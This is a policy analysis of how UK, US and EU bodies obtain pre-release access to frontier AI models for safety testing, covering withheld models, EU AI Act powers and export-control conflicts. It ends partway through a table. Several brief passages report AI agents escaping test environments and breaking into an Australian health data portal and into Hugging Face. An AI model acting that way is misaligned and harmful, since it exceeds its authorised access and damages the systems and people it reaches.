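UK AISI had early access to several of the strongest American models in 2026. In April it was the only non-American government body to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic said the institute also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June (Quartz, 2026). A British minister gave the House of Lords a similar account on 16 June (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

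The institute then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release in early September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed the test in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### The withholding of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. According to The Next Web's summary of a Financial Times report, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations had received access.

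Anthropic disclosed the restriction but did not explain it. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access "as quickly as possible".

British testers could still use the public version, Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on the same day. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. But Fable 5.1 would have been a poor substitute in tests of cyber abilities, because its safeguards redirect several kinds of request, including requests for exploit code, to Anthropic's weaker Opus models.

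The safeguards can lower scores on other tests too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards probably explain much of the difference.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that the institute had lacked access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". This suggests that Anthropic had not singled out Britain.

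According to Mint, De Zoete also pointed to the Astra test and wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a more modest claim than saying it tests every important model.

The committee was already having trouble overseeing the institute. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

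### The request that Politico reported

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

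OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, according to Enikos' Greek account of it, *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

Officials of both governments described the request, so it was very probably real, but its date, its exact wording and the models it covered are not public. ITPro connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched two days before Politico's report. For those models, the request could have affected testing before launch or access to versions with reduced safeguards, but would not have stopped British testers from using the public versions.

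It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". The connection is plausible because Anthropic said it was coordinating foreign access with the government, but the company has not confirmed the connection, and it is not publicly known whether the request came before 1 September.

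### The announcement of 12 October

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced on 12 October that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" for UK AISI to the most powerful models before release. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says this reverses a US policy that had required White House approval before such access. The Telegraph, which first reported the change, wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

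Narayan also confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. This is good evidence that the institute still had access to important American models. It is weaker evidence about the September request, because Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Narayan did not list all the models under evaluation, so his announcement did not establish whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

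His use of "retain" was consistent with the government's earlier position, since ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Developers could also still use the executive order's 30-day review, which would let the US government test a model before UK AISI did.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release. | The Cabinet Office and de Zoete confirmed it on the record. |
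| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 at its release. | De Zoete wrote this to Byrne, and Anthropic's announcement agrees. |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI. | Three unnamed sources, including an American and a British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. | An inference that Anthropic has not confirmed |
| UK AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon in October. | Narayan confirmed it on the record. |
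| The White House withdrew its request. | Press reports, partly supported by Narayan's speech |

### US first or US only

Under a US-first policy, UK AISI waits until American officials have finished their review, while under a US-only policy it doesn't get the model at all. Politico described a request for US-first testing. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, access looked more like US-only, although the company said it meant to include foreign partners later.

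The two policies can have the same result for testing before release. If American officials take 30 days and the developer launches the model on day 31, a foreign institute has almost no time to find a problem that could delay the launch.

The senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The Astra test fits this claim if American officials had finished testing Astra before OpenAI gave it to the British government. The dates when each government received the model do not appear to be public.

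The agencies had until 1 August to set up the framework. A full 30-day review starting then would have ended on 31 August, only days before OpenAI began to release Astra. But 30 days is the maximum, so the review could have been shorter, and officials could have started it earlier. The test rules out a policy of always making foreign institutes wait until after the release.

The claim is harder to accept for earlier models. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview almost two months before Trump signed the executive order. It also had access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release on 9 June, when the agencies had only had a week to work on the framework. The US government also tested those two models and may have tested them first, but Bloomberg called the September request a "change of US policy". The official may have been describing a recent practice as an established one.

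### The case for waiting and the British reply

The US government says it wants to secure American systems before developers share new models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, because American agencies could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before anyone else could exploit them. Each additional tester, even one from an allied government, also adds some risk of a leak.

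The reason for testing at home first is weaker for Mythos 5.1, because Fable 5.1 can also find vulnerabilities in source code and Anthropic offered it to the public on the same day. Members of the public could therefore use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities while UK AISI was still waiting for Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1's safeguards block exploit development, so the US government still had a reason to be careful with Mythos 5.1, which is less restricted.

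The British government avoided criticising Washington, saying that it was working closely with the US government and the companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". For example, the day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

This reply is a reason for other countries to take part in testing, but not for them to do so at the same time as the United States. The better argument for early British access is that Britain has its own systems to protect. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. If American agencies get a stronger model several weeks before their British counterparts, they may learn of weaknesses in widely used software while British agencies are still exposed to them. A short American review followed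 by a proper British test before launch would meet most of both governments' concerns, provided the developer was willing to delay the launch if necessary.

### Why a developer would comply

OpenAI had already accepted a similar request in June. The Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model's launch in advance. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

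News of that request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI could see that a company with a comparable model might be forced to do the same if it refused. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the government's treatment of Anthropic affects industry compliance with the voluntary framework.

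In July CNBC quoted a White House official who described participation as voluntary and denied that the government approves new models. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports the comment but says developers will need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A company that is legally free to refuse may still expect to be harmed if it does.

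Developers can also benefit commercially from complying. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, which makes the government a large customer. Anthropic also needed the government's cooperation for its own plans. It had worked with the government to develop a programme for access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, and it wanted to offer the model to foreign partners. A dispute over one British test could have put these plans at risk.

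Turning down UK AISI, by contrast, has no comparable legal or commercial consequences, because its published agreements with developers are not binding. The company mainly loses a skilled tester, which matters if it wants to find faults before launch, especially since UK AISI had broken through Fable 5's safeguards within hours. But the benefit of another test is uncertain, while a company that has just watched its competitor lose access to the world market knows that a dispute with Washington can seriously damage its business.

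Some developers may also agree with the government. A company that believes its model could help attackers may think it reasonable to let American agencies fix their systems first, and a request for a delay is easier to accept than a ban.

### Britain's offer to test for other countries

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used the UN General Assembly in September to promote UK AISI as a leader in international AI safety. He wants the UK to act as an "honest broker" between countries and to help draw up common standards for frontier AI. He plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency next year. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

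UK AISI is a strong candidate for this role. The Star reports that it has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two figures may not cover the same period, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". For a country with a small institute, relying on British testers would be much cheaper than building an equivalent team.

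UK AISI can't guarantee that it will have access to the models. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement with the US would last, he said that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation. His caution was justified because access depends on the goodwill of the US government and the developers. Lobbying by one minister may have helped to restore it, and a less friendly meeting or a new security scare could end it again.

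Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, considers it "unserious" for a UK AI strategy to rely on UK AISI beyond the next two years. According to The Next Web, he reasons that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, Britain's offer could make its own access less secure, because American officials may be more reluctant to share a model with an institute that also works for other governments. The October announcement is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, since the US government apparently gave way to an ally that was openly seeking a global role.

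Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on developers volunteering for tests "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require a test before a developer sells a model in the UK. This would give UK AISI much stronger grounds to insist on testing, but it would not stop the US government from asking for a delay or requiring a license. The developer might then launch the model later in Britain, or not at all.

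Countries that rely on UK AISI would also need to know which models and versions it had tested, and how long before release. Otherwise, if the institute had never received a model, they could mistake the lack of a British warning for a good result. In September, they would have had to learn from newspapers and a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

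## When the European Union asks for access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU AI Act to order a developer to provide information and give testers access to its model, and to fine a company that refuses. No national testing institute in the United States or Britain can order such access. By November, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask for information. EU bodies negotiated their access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

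### The powers in force since August 2026

According to the European Commission, the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. The AI Office normally starts by talking to the developer. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence that gets more demanding at each step.

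The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. This power could cover unpublished test reports, so the Commission might obtain findings that a developer would not have volunteered.

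If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. In that case, the office does not have to request information first, which could save weeks. In both cases, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states have seats.

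Article 92 mentions access through an API and access to source code, but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. If those employees can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the Commission's testers could ask for it too. None of the published British memoranda promises access nearly this broad.

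The Commission can require a developer to turn off logging of the Commission's testers, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This helps the evaluator, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But developers also use logs to detect stolen accounts.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could reasonably argue that testing how often a model refuses harmful requests requires an API but not a copy of the weights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the Act's confidentiality rules, which limit authorities to data that is "strictly necessary", are a bigger weakness because a company could delay a regulator simply by calling its material a trade secret. The Commission partly addressed this a year later. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can now make a company justify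 each claim of secrecy, and it may treat a document as non-confidential if the company does not. The confidentiality rules also mainly govern how officials handle information they have received. They give a developer no clear right to withhold it, although a dispute over what is strictly necessary could still cause delay.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, either through an open call or from its scientific panel, a group of independent specialists that advises the AI Office. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This requirement is awkward because many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the developers. The developer whose model is being tested can object to an appointment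 but cannot veto it.

A developer that fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

Before fining a company, the Commission must show it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards slow the process, and a developer in a hurry to launch might accept the risk of a fine.

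The Commission's strongest measure is to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned this option on 11 September, after a series of incidents with AI agents, but only for "extreme cases". In an emergency, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act.

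### Models that are not on the EU market

These powers are least certain before a model's release, when testing is most useful. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined over Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it on the market, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The same article points to an exception in the EU's guidelines, which treat a model used only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. If Anthropic used an unreleased model to run part of a service it sells in Germany, the Commission could argue that the Act applied.

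Limited releases are harder to classify. Under the Act, a company makes a model available in the EU if it supplies the model for use there in the course of business, even free of charge. A developer that lets one European bank try a model may therefore have placed it on the market. To avoid this, a cautious company could exclude European organisations from an early programme.

Accounts differ on what power the Commission has before a model is released. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can evaluate models at that stage. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase. The official added that the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened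 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute even this because the Act has an exemption for research. The text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory exempts models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which does not cover a model that a company means to sell. Article 2(8) gives the lawyers a better argument because it excludes research, testing and development work done before a model goes on the market.

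Some duties begin earlier. The Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office can learn that a model is coming, and a developer may choose to discuss it. UK AISI has often tested models several weeks before launch by agreement, but it is doubtful that the AI Office could insist on doing so.

### The negotiations over Mythos

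In April 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview while the EU's authorities had almost no information about it. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency said it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model directly.

Regnier said on 11 May that Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). The article offers two explanations: the White House opposed wider access on security grounds, and Anthropic may have preferred testers it already trusted. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with UK AISI. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would apply even if the White House had no objection.

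OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access. In May its executive George Osborne, a former British finance minister, wrote to offer a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes the two sides as still in talks, while Schaefer writes that OpenAI was already sharing the model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the offer, since it could present itself as the more cooperative supplier while European politicians were criticising its rival. There is no public sign that the US government objected.

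The Commission also tried to use its future powers as leverage. Regnier said that once those powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to meet Anthropic. That weekend, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing.

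The Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had offered the EU access to its Mythos model, but the two sides had not settled the terms. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, which draws partly on CNBC, reported on 2 June that Anthropic had also needed to ask the US government for special permission to share Mythos with the EU. The article does not say which officials Anthropic asked or under what rule. No published export rule clearly required permission for remote use at that time, so the requirement was probably an informal understanding.

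Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. On 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the order, the Commission said that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (as worded in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). The Commission promised to step up the talks.

ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, 101 days after the Commission confirmed the offer. The export order was in force for only 18 of those days, so the rest of the delay must have had other causes. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, mentions months of argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and says that access for foreign institutions remained unresolved after the White House eased its restrictions.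 It is not public how much of the remaining delay came from Washington and how much from the contract.

ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. However, it was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It had already received earlier OpenAI models, as Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* reports. UK AISI had tested Astra before its launch, but the Commission's announcement did not show that ENISA had done so.

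It is hard to tell whether the new powers helped. Anthropic gave ENISA access within six weeks after they took effect, but the Commission has not said that they made a difference, and OpenAI had begun cooperating months earlier. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so it is unclear how much safeguards limited its tests.

The EU may also lack the staff to use more access. A right to inspect a model's weights is much less useful without engineers who know how to run and alter a frontier model. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The whole office had more than 125 staff in April, but The Decoder describes slow hiring and rigid pay.

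### The first formal requests

The AI Office had sent its first information requests by early October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily provided documents, which the office considered insufficient.

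On 6 November the office sent the two companies more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it asked how many times their agents had escaped from tests, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Commission was still analysing the answers to the earlier requests, and she said formal investigations were possible.

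No demand under Article 92 for access to a model has become public. The information requests could be a step toward one, because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient.

### When American and European orders conflict

A developer could not obey both a Commission demand for access to a frontier model within three weeks and a BIS letter forbidding access by any foreign person, because the letter would cover the Commission and its staff. No court or regulator has publicly decided such a case. In June 2026 the Commission did not yet have the power to demand access, and as of September it is not known to have demanded access to Mythos 5.1.

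A developer in this position would almost certainly obey the US government. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for the individuals responsible, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Violating the AI Act can lead to a large fine and the loss of the EU market, but not to a prison sentence.

The developer would ask the Commission or the Court of Justice to take the American order into account. The Commission can fine a developer only for acting "intentionally or negligently", and the fine must be proportionate. Refusing access on a lawyer's advice is plainly intentional, so the developer would probably do better to argue that a fine would be disproportionate.

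The court considered a related argument in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment, when American exporters accused of fixing prices pointed to a US law that exempted export cartels. The judges rejected the argument because US law permitted the cartels but did not require them. They therefore did not have to decide what would happen if the two legal systems imposed contradictory requirements. The distinction between permitting and requiring conduct matters here because the White House has used both binding orders and informal requests.

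| US position | Can the developer lawfully meet the Commission's demand? | Its excuse for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| BIS forbids all foreign access to the model. | Only with a license | Strong |
| BIS forbids foreign access to a less restricted version. | For the public version, yes; for the other, only with a license | Strong for the less restricted version |
| The White House informally asks the developer to wait. | Yes | Weak, because the company could legally say no |
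| There is no US restriction. | Yes | None from American law |

A selective restriction on foreign access would cause more trouble than a total ban, because under a total ban European customers would lose the model too and the Commission would have less reason to examine it urgently. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could argue that it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, since the weights are identical. It could then demand the access that Anthropic's employees have, which might include use without the safeguards. Anthropic could reply that Mythos 5.1 is a separate product that it has not placed on the EU market. The broad wording of the implementing regulation favours the Commission, but in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

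The developer could try to avoid the conflict by applying for a license that names the AI Office. It could also ask the Commission for more time, which the implementing regulation allows if the developer gives reasons before the deadline. A court would look much more favorably on a developer that had promptly applied for a license and handed over every document it legally could than on one that had simply refused.

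The Commission could limit its demand to information that the American order of June did not cover. It could also appoint an American expert to test the model inside the United States, since the order applied only to foreign persons. But a detailed report to the Commission might contain controlled technology, and BIS could object that the expert was merely acting on behalf of a foreign government.

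If neither approach worked, the Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in the EU. Neither penalty would produce an evaluation, and a restriction would also hurt European customers. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could try to add American export law to the statute's list, but then the developer's European subsidiaries would be unable to obey both EU and American law, and the AI Office would still not have a model to test.

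The US government could solve the problem most easily, by exempting named EU bodies from its order, but in June it refused a similar exemption to Britain, a closer partner in AI testing. It also increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to The Next Web, so the Commission would have to expect retaliation if it fined an American company for obeying an American order. I expect all three sides to prefer a quiet compromise, most likely late access to a version with some safeguards.

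### Passing findings to other governments

Article 78 of the AI Act limits what the Commission can do with any confidential findings it obtains. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Officials must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must accept the same duties.

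The Commission can share information most freely inside the EU. Article 78 preserves the rights of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings, and it does not require the developer's consent. If the AI Office found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could warn the responsible authorities in all 27 countries, which would have to keep the confidential details secret. The French institute, INESIA, could probably receive the findings too if France treats it as a relevant authority under the Act, but Article 78 gives it no right to demand them.

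Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information "where necessary" with regulatory authorities outside the EU, if their country has a confidentiality arrangement with it that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also respect any relevant international and trade agreements. Again, the developer does not have to consent. This route is clearer than any in the American or British confidentiality laws, but it may not reach the institutes best able to use the findings. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI regulates AI companies, so a strict reading of Article 78 would exclude both. A broad reading might include them. Alternatively, the Commission could send the findings to a British regulator, which could consult UK AISI if the arrangement allowed it.

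ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 are a separate matter because Anthropic supplied the model voluntarily. The terms are not public and may restrict what ENISA can tell even the AI Office. One advantage of a formal demand under Article 92 is that the Commission would receive the results under rules that already provide for sharing.

American export controls could still apply after a developer gave the Commission a copy of its weights. A reexport from Brussels to London would not normally require a license, but a new is-informed letter to the developer could include a condition that the weights stay in Brussels.

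## A testing body with staff from many countries

Under US export law, showing controlled technology to an employee can count as exporting it to that employee's country. An international testing agency with staff from eight countries might therefore have to check several sets of restrictions before all its evaluators can read the same document, a problem that a national institute mostly avoids.

### How the rules treat each employee

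The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out the rules on deemed exports (inside the United States) and deemed reexports (abroad) in sections 734.13 to 734.20 of the EAR. An agency in Vienna makes a deemed reexport if it shows an American developer's source code to a Kenyan employee, but not if it shows the code to an Austrian one.

Only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts for this purpose, so a Brazilian evaluator who later became a Portuguese citizen is treated as Portuguese. The separate US rules on arms exports count every citizenship a person holds or has held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so they would treat the same evaluator as Brazilian too.

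A release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item and learns the technology from it, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. Giving someone a password can require the same permission as giving them the file, if the sender knows the password will lead to an unauthorized release. But storing a properly encrypted file in most foreign countries is not an export. A developer could keep an encrypted copy of its weights in Vienna and would need to consider a license only when it gave the agency the key.

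Section 734.20 relaxes these rules for employers outside the United States that may lawfully receive the technology themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the policy as guidance in 2013 and made it a regulation in 2016, according to its *Deemed Reexport Guidance*. These employers can show the technology to anyone whose country could have received it without a license, and to permanent employees who are nationals only of certain close US partners, including Britain, France and Japan.

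Other permanent employees can see the technology if the employer has procedures to prevent diversion and one further condition is met, such as the employee holding a security clearance from the host country's government, or the employer having screened the employee and obtained a nondisclosure agreement. The employer screens for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel, a home or a salary there, and nationality alone does not disqualify an employee.

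An international agency could have trouble meeting the requirement that staff be "permanent". Employees must normally have a post of at least a year, and contractors must work full time and only for the agency. An engineer on a six-month loan from Kenya's institute would not qualify.

Section 734.20 also applies only when an organisation outside the United States releases the technology. A developer that shows the same material to the same people in San Francisco cannot rely on it, so bringing foreign evaluators to the country can make licensing harder.

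### Ten evaluators in Vienna

Suppose an international agency in Vienna employs two Americans, two Britons and one evaluator each from France, Japan, Singapore, Kenya, Brazil and China. It wants to test an unreleased American model.

Most of what these ten people handle will not be on the control list, so their nationalities will rarely matter. But suppose one test transcript explains how to produce a listed toxin, and that BIS would allow this information to be sent to Austria, Britain, France and Japan without a license but would require one for the other four countries.

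| Evaluators | The agency shows them the transcript in Vienna | The developer shows them the transcript in San Francisco | They use the model in either city under an order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Americans | No license | No license | No license as individuals |
| Two Britons, one French and one Japanese | No license | No license | License |
| One Singaporean, one Kenyan and one Brazilian | No license if they are permanent staff with a clearance or proper screening | License | License |
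| One Chinese | The same, but continuing ties to China would count against the evaluator | License | License |

The last column shows how much broader the June order was than the ordinary rules. It would have covered eight of the ten evaluators, even if they had moved to California.

The two Americans probably could not do the work for everyone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts international organisations as foreign persons, so giving the Americans access as agency employees would arguably give the agency access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have to control internal tools and automated agents that pass prompts to a restricted model. If an American ran a program that sent the model questions written by the Kenyan evaluator, the Kenyan might count as an indirect user.

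### Four requests

The agency begins by asking CAISI for its unpublished results. Under the ordinary rules, it needs CAISI's agreement, and the developer's consent for any confidential material the developer supplied. A BIS license is necessary only if the results contain controlled technology, like the toxin transcript. An order like the one in June would change little, because that order restricted the models and not the findings. It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department would treat the model's own answers as controlled technology. If it did, CAISI could still send a score but might need authorisation to send transcripts.

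The agency then asks for remote access. On the usual reading of the EAR, it needs only the developer's agreement for all ten evaluators to send prompts from Vienna. Under an order like the one in June, the developer would also need a license from BIS, which might be hard to get. Lutnick relied partly on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which sets a presumption of denial for license applications under it.

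It is unsettled whether remote use is an export. Under the Export Control Reform Act, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 4801. Definitions*, "export" "includes" sending an item abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The department could argue that "includes" leaves room for other activities. But the EAR's definition uses "means", which suggests a complete list.

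The department could also base an argument on login credentials. Under section 734.19, a key that lets someone use software needs the same permission as the software, and a new license requirement applies to keys sent afterwards. An API credential somewhat resembles such a key, but the rule refers to software license keys, and BIS is not known to have applied it to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

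The agency's third request is for remote access to a version with reduced safeguards. The EAR have no separate category for this, so formally the agency still needs only the developer's permission, though the developer would probably consult the US government too. A model that does not refuse is more likely to write something like the toxin instructions, and its answer would then be sent to Vienna. It is unclear whether the exporter would be the developer or the evaluator who asked the question. A cautious developer might give access only to staff who could lawfully read such an answer.

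Under an order like the one in June, the developer would need a license for this version too. If BIS restricted only the reduced-safeguard version, the agency could still test the public one.

Finally, the agency asks for the weights. Sending a copy to Vienna is clearly an export, but since the repeal of 4E091 the developer would not normally need a license. The agency could usually let all ten evaluators work on the copy, including the Chinese one, because items outside the control list can ordinarily go to all eight countries. The main obstacle would be getting the developer's consent, though the developer would also have to make sure that it had no reason to expect a prohibited use, such as use by Chinese military intelligence.

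Under an order like the one in June, the developer would need a license to send the weights to Vienna, and the agency would need one to pass them to another organisation there. The deemed-export rules cover technology and source code but not object code, so it is unclear whether they cover weights. BIS classified weights as technology in 4E091, but that entry no longer exists. Mayer Brown notes that the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that it has done so since at least 1996, before models of this kind existed.

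If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought 4E091 back in its old form, the location of the agency's headquarters could matter more than its employees' citizenship. BIS exempted people who worked for organisations headquartered in favoured countries from the deemed-export requirement, even if they were not citizens of those countries. The Netherlands was a favoured country, so an agency in The Hague might have needed no license for its copy or its staff. BIS would have started from a presumption of denial for an agency in Vienna, because Austria was not on the list.

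BIS could also exempt the agency by name. The 26 June letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, extended to the foreign employees of each listed organisation. Similar wording would cover all ten evaluators without anyone having to sort them by nationality.

### License Exception GOV

BIS already lets some international inspectors receive American items without a license for each transfer, mainly under License Exception GOV (section 740.11 of the EAR). The details below come from the text in force on 8 June 2026, in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

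| Recipient | What the exception allows | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
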